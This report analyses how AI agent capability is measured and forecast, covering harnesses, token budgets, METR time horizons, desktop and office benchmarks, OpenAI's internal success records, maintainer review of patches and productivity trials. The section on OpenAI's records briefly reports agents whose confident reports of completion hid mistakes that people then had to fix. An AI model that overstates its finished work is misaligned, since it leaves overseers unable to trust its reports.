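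The evidence on whether newer models need less help from their harnesses is mixed. AISI saw the two kinds of system begin to converge on SWE-bench, but could not tell whether harnesses were losing value, the benchmark was saturating, or harness developers were lagging behind the new models. Liu and Han's results also seem to show the benefit of harnesses fading, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every harness, while weaker models' results varied more between harnesses.

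Other results are evidence against the idea that harness effects fade as models improve. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structure. In Donahue's data, the gap between harnesses grew by 2.6 points for each year later a model was released, though this is weak evidence because of how Donahue picked the cases. The Terminal-Bench 4 results of Li and colleagues show no clear relation between a model's ability and how much the harness matters. From the worst harness to the best, Claude Opus 5 gained 1.1 in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra 0.5, GLM-5.3 0.5, Kimi K3 1.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.2. The DeepSeek figure is based on only two solved tasks in one harness and six in another.

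Saturation can make a constant harness effect appear to fade. As models' scores on a fixed benchmark approach 100%, the gap in percentage points between harnesses shrinks even if the gap in log-odds stays the same, and the gap in points can reappear on harder tasks. To show that the effect is really fading, researchers would have to find smaller log-odds gaps for newer models on tasks that those models still often fail.

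Developers may also train a model on work done in a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness, while versions without this training varied far less. If this becomes common, a large gap between a model's scores in two harnesses may mean only that it was trained in one of them. A forecast based on a fixed harness would then underestimate future models trained for a different one.

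## Experiments that change the budget or the environment

Besides choosing a harness, an evaluator decides how many tokens a system may use and what setting it works in. Some researchers have kept the model and harness fixed and raised the token limit. Others have tested models on desktop work, office tasks and open-ended research instead of METR's tidy software tasks. Larger budgets raise scores a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Outside software, the time a person needs for a task is often a poor predictor of whether an AI system can do it.

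### Scores as a curve over tokens

Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks with unlimited tokens. The older one solves six, using at most 5 million tokens on each. The newer one solves nine, using at most 5 million tokens on each of six tasks and between 8 and 20 million on each of the other three. An evaluator who stops every run at 5 million tokens records six out of ten for both systems and sees no progress.

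McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for this effect in six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran every model in the same simple harness, with ten runs per task, and raised the limit well above what evaluators usually allow. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced its older parts with a summary. A model could submit any number of answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

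| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

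The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems, so one more solution adds 8.3 points. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already allow so many tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

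Counting a run as a success if any of its answers is correct also overstates the benefit of a larger budget to a user who can't tell which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct fix kept it.

### Low limits and long tasks

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared 78 of its cybersecurity tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks, and recorded the fewest tokens any system had needed to solve each one. That number rose as the time a human needs to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rises more steeply than the fitted relation,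 so neither can safely be used to estimate how many tokens a month-long task would need.

The token limit also changes the time horizon. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best systems had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. If systems had failed tasks only because they ran out of tokens, a budget 20 times as large should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold. It grew about sevenfold, so the systems must have failed some long tasks for other reasons.

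Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend is steeper at the higher limit. For models released over the past year, AISI's growth rate was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate at the lower limit, to 2.9 months. Two forecasters using the same models and tasks could therefore disagree by years about when systems will handle a month-long task if they set different token limits.

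Not every token limit holds models back. METR's limit of 8 million tokens was already more than Claude Opus 4.5 needed, but the same limit may constrain later models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that scores level off at some number of tokens for models from every period, and that this number has grown over time. It estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much compute when running the model to make up for the lost performance.

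### How far extra spending goes

Once a system can start on a task, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million.

An evaluator can compare such gains with those from repeated attempts. Suppose a system makes ten independent attempts at a task with a graded result, and the evaluator keeps the best. If there are no ties, the best attempt has a 10 in 11 chance of beating one further attempt, or odds of 10 to 1. With a hundred attempts, the odds are 100 to 1. A tenfold increase in the odds is worth 400 points on the Elo scale, used for chess ratings, so making ten times as many attempts always gains 400 points.

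*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares this yardstick with agents that keep working on one attempt. At the largest budgets, every system gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase across all the benchmarks combined. At that stage, restarting several times and keeping the best result is a better use of the money, provided someone can tell which result is best.

On other tasks, starting again does not help. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* shows that successful runs of the same task need similar numbers of tokens. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, a hundred attempts of 1 million each will almost certainly all fail. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the system's actions keep changing its environment, such as a set of project files.

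The same regularity could reduce the compute needed for forecasting. Twenty runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, although the full test needs up to 27 billion tokens. The shorter runs did not show which new tasks a new model would solve.

A larger budget also helps only if the system uses it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that simply allowing agents more tool calls did not improve their performance (*Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*). McFadyen and colleagues addressed this by prompting the model, after each answer, to improve it or try another approach.

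Some work needs budgets far beyond any of these tests. AISI reports that one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks. One billion tokens is 400 times the 2.5 million AISI used as its standard limit, so a forecast about the best systems has to state how much their owners would be willing to spend.

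### The expenditure horizon

A curve over tokens shows what additional spending on an AI agent achieves, but not whether spending the same money on people would achieve more. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing the two with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the money at budgets below this point, and the human does at budgets above it.

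METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each step. After correcting for the language model's tendency to guess too low, METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The two contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

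METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, for tokens and computing power, to speed up a version from March 2026. Its harness prompted them to continue, because agents often stop without trying very hard. METR also reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times, since training times vary by chance. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

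If $A(x)$ is the percentage speedup that an agent achieves for $x$ dollars, the expenditure horizon $x^*$ satisfies

$$A(x^*)=\frac{x^*}{2500}$$

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon. After spending $3,300, it had gained about 1.3%, as much as people would for the same money. Its final gain was about 1.5%, which would cost about $3,750 in human work, so most of the remaining budget added very little.

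The figures depend heavily on what human work costs, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes in the top row, and the $14,400 is more than any run spent. A forecaster can use the measure to compare models that differ widely, but a gap like the one between these two is weak evidence of a real difference.

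Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person at $1,000. METR's explanation is that agents can make only the easy improvements, and the first run has already made them. The speedrun's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth only about half to 60% of the measured speedup. Agents had also contributed to the March version, which left fewer easy gains.

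The experiment has two large gaps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test the newest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also measured agents working alone, and a person who chooses when to use an agent might do better than an agent or a person working alone. The measure could still mark a useful milestone. It exists only while agents' returns fall faster than people's, so that the two curves cross. If the curves stopped crossing across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

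### Time limits, step limits and machines

Many evaluators limit hours or steps instead of tokens, and these limits can lower scores too. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a system uses before it hits each published limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the estimates ranged from 932,000 tokens to 7.3 million for a 3.3-hour limit. Raising the longest limit added only 1.3 points, but AISI's gain of about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens suggests that the shortest limits lower scores substantially.

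A limit in hours also makes the score depend on how fast the company's servers run. If the servers produced text at half the speed, 3.3 hours would allow roughly 3.7 million tokens instead of 7.3 million. Two evaluators could get different scores for the same model, harness and time limit, and part of a new model's gain could come from faster hardware.

There is less evidence on the machine the agent works on. METR ran its NanoGPT agents with one machine and later with four. With four, the agents waited less between experiments, spent money on tokens about twice as fast, and seemed to try slightly more ambitious ideas. METR calls these observations informal, and it also changed the software for running experiments. Neither METR nor McFadyen and colleagues varied processor speed or memory alone.

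### Desktop work that people find easy

METR's tasks mostly run through a command line, which suits language models. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests ordinary work on a computer screen. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading the policy, collecting receipts from email, matching them with bank charges and reacting to a message that arrives halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

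The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed roughly 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Most failed attempts were partly or nearly complete. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, but a task counted as complete only if every requirement was met.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, which implies a success rate of about 92% on 45-minute tasks. But its successor, Opus 4.7, completed only 20–24% of the OSWorld tasks shorter than 45 minutes.

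Length still mattered, since agents completed none of the tasks above 163 minutes, but short tasks were not reliably easy. Of the tasks that take a person under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents (five models averaged below 0.3 out of 1) and only 11.1% were easy (an average above 0.7). These percentages fit a group of 9, 18 or 27 tasks, so at most 12 short tasks were hard. The average also includes at least one model that earned only about 22% overall, so the result is weaker evidence about the best systems than about AI systems in general.

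The transcripts suggest why short tasks can be hard. In one, a pop-up moves around a booking page. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. In another, a chat message changes the rules for purchase orders while the agent is reading a different request, and the agent misses the change. Agents scored lowest where they had to find information that the instructions left out, keep track of many items, settle conflicts between sources or follow changes during the task.

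These are plausible causes, but the researchers labeled the features of each task and looked at where agents failed. They did not run the same task with and without a moving pop-up, and a task with one may be hard for other reasons too.

### Human time outside software

Office work gives stronger evidence that human time can be a poor measure of difficulty. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The workers reported how long each task takes a person and rated whether a manager would accept the answer without changes. Across 41 models, 60% of answers met that standard.

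Mertens and colleagues found that when a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length is about 2.0 per tenfold increase, which would lower the same 60% to 17%. In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of length.

A time horizon means little when the curve is this flat. Their equation gives a horizon of about 100 hours at a 50% success rate and about three seconds at 80%. On METR's original suite, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

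The doubling time becomes misleading too. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks went from 60% to 70%, a rise of 0.44 in log-odds over 15 months. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08, so the same rise equals more than five doublings, or one every 2.7 months. Someone who saw only the doubling time would think office automation was advancing rapidly, but the success rate rose by about 8 percentage points a year.

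Part of the flatness may come from the method. The workers estimated the times, and random errors in those estimates would weaken any link with success. Raters may also miss mistakes in long answers more often than a program that tests code would. GPT-4 selected only tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time, so the sample leaves out much of the work that AI can't help with.

Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in video understanding, so forecasters working outside software should first check how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If it hardly falls, forecasting the success rate on a named type of task is more informative than forecasting task length.

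### Judgment and messy tasks

For its November 2026 update, METR added two tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

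These results fit the view that training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer. But both tasks differ from coding in several ways, including the subject, the lack of a clear standard and the taste of the judges, and the results don't show which of these matters most. Kinniment and colleagues ran only one round of testing, so they would have to give later models the same tasks to measure how fast models are improving.

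In its original 2025 study, METR listed 16 ways in which real work is messier than its tasks, gave each task a messiness score, and compared success rates on the messier and cleaner halves. Witkin points out that no model's success rate exceeded 30% on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the study's main result. On its page about time horizons, METR accepts much of the criticism. It says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, that agents did worse on messier ones, and that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 8 hours of a professional's job.

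The 30% comes from models available in early 2025, when the best had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Messier tasks may also take people longer, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of length. A forecast depends on whether the gap between messy and clean work stays constant. Suppose messiness lowers the log-odds of success by 1.2 for every model. At METR's slope, this cuts the horizon to a quarter, for example from 40 hours to 10. Messy work then trails clean work by two doublings, or about seven months at the pace METR measured in November. If developers instead improve their models mainly through tasks that a computer can check, the gap could widen each year. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on forecasts of human-level AI, lists the nature of this gap among the field's four biggest unresolved questions.

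### Which features are known to raise difficulty

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed one feature and kept the tasks the same. Success fell sharply when Huang and colleagues made goals ambiguous and when Arnal and colleagues removed the proof checker.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling models in half of the runs whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score from about 24% to 50% with this feedback and to 33% without it. The feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model can run code, and made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks. Most real tasks offer no such signal, so models reached 50% in an unusually helpful environment.

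The evidence for other features is only suggestive. Changing instructions, moving screens, scattered information and general messiness are all associated with lower scores, but tasks with these features also differ in other ways. The effect of slow feedback is uncertain because these experiments gave feedback either immediately or not at all. METR suspects that working with or against other agents makes tasks harder, but its original suite had no tasks that could test this.

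OSWorld 2.0 could be used to test some of these directly, because the benchmark runs its own email and chat services and controls when a message arrives. An experiment could run each task twice, once with the change in instructions arriving halfway through and once with the final instructions given at the start. Only 10 of the 108 tasks currently have a changing environment and 6 have moving screens, so detecting anything but a large effect would require more tasks.

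## Records of agents at work

In September 2026, OpenAI began to publish how often AI agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them, and Google DeepMind followed. These records cover work with real requests, the company's own code and a user who can step in, conditions that tests rarely reproduce. But researchers hand over different work as agents improve. A rise in the success rate can come from better agents, easier requests or both, so a forecaster has to look at what people delegated before extending the trend.

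### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

In October 2026, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, by OpenAI's estimate, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates count only tasks that the agents completed on their own.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's November report, some of them by way of iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broader than others, so they may overlap.

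| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model) | 25% |

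Monitoring a run mostly means reading its records and reporting what they show, while inference code has to work inside a large existing system. This difference may explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, but the inference tasks may also have been longer.

OpenAI described its method in a first report on September 6. An agentic classifier, an AI system that can investigate before it decides, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI then sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. The success judgments are also estimates, because a classifier can mistake a confident report for a finished job. TechRadar notes that work which looked complete sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to fix.

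The September charts also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 100 sessions contain 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain cases, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

In September, OpenAI counted a task as successful even if the researcher had stepped in to help. Researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. OpenAI revised its method for November, so forecasters should not combine the September and November series into one.

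The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. This is compatible with a success rate of only 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks a month later, because the announcement specifies no success rate, and the 35% covers whatever researchers asked for, clearly specified or not, and excludes their help.

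### How delegation changes the average

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks people give it are easy. A year later, a better agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones. People now trust it with harder work, so half of its tasks are hard.

| | Success, first year | Share of tasks | Success, second year | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
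| Easy tasks | 90% | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| All tasks | 76% | | 65% | |

Overall success falls by 11 points even though the agent improved on both kinds of task. Overall success can also rise when the agent hasn't improved. If the agent stayed at 90% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones while the share of easy tasks went from 50% to 80%, overall success would rise from 55% to 76%.

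An analyst who knows the success rate and share of each kind of task can correct for changes in the mix of tasks by holding the mix fixed. Success rises from 76% to 83% with the first year's mix and from 55% to 65% with the second year's. Because the size of the improvement depends on the mix, forecasters of workplace success have to specify the mix they assume.

OpenAI's length bands control for part of this problem by comparing tasks of similar length, but they don't control for the type of work within a band. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

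In OpenAI's September data, researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which should lower the success rate. They were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, which should raise it, because these uses are close to the two types of work at the top of the table.

A change in the mix of tasks alone is unlikely to account for the whole rise. The widest gap between task types in the table is 54 points, between monitoring and inference code. If agents had been as good in March as in October, at least 43% of the tasks in the band would have had to change from the hardest type to the easiest to raise the success rate by 23 points. This calculation assumes that the rates in the table also hold within the band, and tasks of the same type could also differ widely in difficulty. Still, a shift of that size in seven months would be remarkable, so better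 agents probably produced a good part of the gain.

Spending on agents rose at the same time. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $1,500 a day in September and $2,400 in October, and those of researchers in the top tenth cost at least $23,000 a day. According to Infobae, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. These figures are per researcher, so they don't show whether agents spent more on each task or did more tasks. If some of the money paid for longer or repeated attempts, the success rate would have risen even with the same model.

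### Workplace horizons and benchmark horizons

In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam compared 80% horizons, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The horizon was about nine minutes in the figures Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. It was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's figures, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The horizons he derived from the ECI, Epoch AI's index of model ability, were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also says the gap is growing.

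These ratios imply benchmark horizons of about six and nine hours. METR's chart of 80% horizons ended at four hours, with Claude Mythos Preview, so the ratios depend on converting ECI points to hours beyond the measured range. The conversion still looks reasonable, because METR's November estimate of about 40 hours at 50% success would give roughly eight hours at 80% if the usual ratio of five to one still held.

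A rough version of the workplace horizon follows from OpenAI's two October figures. Taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the two-to-four-hour band and 5.7 hours as the middle of the next, the bands are one doubling apart. The log-odds of success fall from −0.16 to −0.62 between them, so the slope is 0.46 per doubling, flatter than METR's 0.6. Extending that line in both directions, and doing the same for March, gives the following horizons:

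| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The 16-minute estimate agrees with Naam's figure partly by luck, because the calculation doesn't account for bad requests and extrapolates the line far below the shortest task in the two bands. OpenAI's success rates on short tasks would give a better estimate.

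In the same seven months, a horizon with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold. On these numbers, Naam is right that the gap at 80% success widened a lot, but at 50% success it widened by less than half.

The two rows differ so much because of the slope. Agents improved slightly more on the longer band (1.3 in log-odds) than on the shorter one (1.0), which flattened the line. On a flat line, a task has to be very short before agents succeed 80% of the time, so the 80% horizon hardly moved even though success on tasks of several hours at least doubled. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same gains in log-odds would mean the horizon doubled every 3.3 to 4 months, which is METR's own pace. Whether workplace progress lags behind the benchmarks therefore depends on how one converts success rates into hours. For a forecast about OpenAI's researchers, the success rate on two-to-four-hour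 tasks is safer to extrapolate than either horizon.

#### What could account for the gap

METR times people who are skilled but new to the project, and it has long expected an expert in the particular field to be much faster, by up to ten times according to Naam. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the company's code, a task that METR would call ten hours long might count as one hour at OpenAI. That would cut the gap from 33-fold to about threefold without any difference in what the agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, states that its long-range forecast would hold even if the absolute lengths were wrong by a factor of ten.

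At METR's slope, a modest drop in agents' success rate, from 80% on benchmark tasks to 59% on workplace tasks of the same length, would explain the remaining factor of 3.3. But this assumes experts are ten times as fast, the top of METR's range. If they are only three times as fast, an 11-fold gap remains, and success would have to fall from 80% to 33%.

A difference in tasks could produce a drop of that size. METR's suite consists mostly of work that a program can score, while researchers at OpenAI also ask for inference code and new training environments, which agents usually get wrong. The gap between 79% on monitoring and 25% on inference code is 2.4 in log-odds. At METR's slope, that is equivalent to a 16-fold difference in task length, assuming that the two kinds of task take people equally long.

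Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change during the work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Unclear requests like these reduce the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If 15% of requests were impossible to satisfy, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which at METR's slope means tasks one-fifth as long. To reach 50% overall, it would need to succeed on 59% of the others, which shortens the horizon by only a third. Naam adjusts for bad requests to remove this effect, and he finds that uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. The correct size of the adjustment is still a guess, since nobody has counted how many of the requests a skilled colleague could have satisfied.

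These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the 33-fold gap comes from a difference in how the two sides time people, it is a constant factor equal to about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace, and workplace agents would reach today's benchmark horizon in the spring of 2028. If the gap instead comes from work that is hard to specify or check, it will last as long as models improve mainly on other kinds of work, and the delay could grow.

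### Code that maintainers would accept

Another part of the gap may come from how success is judged. A benchmark accepts a patch if the tests pass, but a project's maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. METR (2026) had maintainers judge patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in Python libraries. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

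Maintainers also reject some human work, and two maintainers may disagree about the same patch. METR allowed for this by mixing human-written patches into the reviews, as LeadDev describes, and using their acceptance rate as a baseline. Even with this correction, about half of the passing AI patches would not have been merged, with the rejected share ranging from half to two-thirds depending on the model. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev. They objected to poor code quality, changes that broke other parts of the project, and patches that did not properly fix the bug.

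This difference in standards has a large effect on a forecast. If a system passes the tests on 80% of the bugs and maintainers accept half of what passes, its success rate by the maintainers' standard is 40%. That is a drop of 1.8 in log-odds, or an eightfold difference in time horizon at METR's slope. Someone who saw only the test results would expect twice as much usable code as the project would get.

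METR does not present the result as a basic limit on what the agents can do. Human contributors usually get comments on a rejected patch and try again, but the agents could not. Many of their rejected patches might have been accepted after one round of comments. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the 50% figure should not be applied to current models. METR found some signs that quality as judged by maintainers improves more slowly than benchmark scores, which would widen the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

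### The trial of developer productivity

Test results and success rates do not show how much time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes a developer three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and the developer does it by hand after a failure. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves 29%. If checking takes an hour and a half, the expected time is about 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

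METR has tried to measure the saving directly. Experienced open-source developers list the tasks they plan to do, and METR randomly decides for each one whether they may use AI. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised many people because developers generally believe the tools help them.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those 10 developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

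METR considers even these estimates unreliable because AI had become so useful that more developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Developers kept the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, an average saving of 23%. If the developer withholds three of those four, the trial measures an average saving of 11% on the remaining seven.

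Several other things made the result harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers never finished tasks on which they could not use AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate, but that the data provide very little evidence of how much larger. Its *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that recent models materially speed up developers.

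Workers at AI companies may be even less willing to give the tools up. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers surveyed at OpenAI would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. This preference doesn't measure a speedup, but it suggests that a company would have trouble recruiting its best AI users for a trial like METR's.

METR has listed several alternatives, including setting developers fixed tasks and having each developer use AI either for everything or for nothing. The second design would drive away still more of the people who depend on AI. METR's *Notes* also describe an attempt by Amy Deng to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains from 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code. Using transcripts avoids having to recruit people to work without AI, but the analyst has to guess how long the work would have taken without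 it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies care about these records partly because agents that help with AI research could speed up the whole capability trend. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material included benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and agent spending, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

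METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released. Three such models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Someone who tracks only public models would see the acceleration later and underestimate it until then.

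METR's overall judgment is more cautious than the interval. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and calls that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then at 80% Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance.

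#### Evidence on how much AI contributed

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It has less evidence about how much AI contributed. In informal polls, staff using the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own.

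Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's own scale for AI involvement in its work, from none to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person oversees it. The share of Anthropic's measured research work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work had reached full autonomy. Like OpenAI's success rates, this share can change when people reorganize their work as well as when models improve.

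Another estimate comes from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic models this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. The gain in output is much smaller than the gain in code because coding is only part of research. In a simple model of this type, if coding accounts for a third of the value of the work and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. Kwa assumes that each line is worth as much as it was before 2025, and the maintainers' objections to AI-written code are one reason to doubt this. Colleagues at METR also dispute the modeling.

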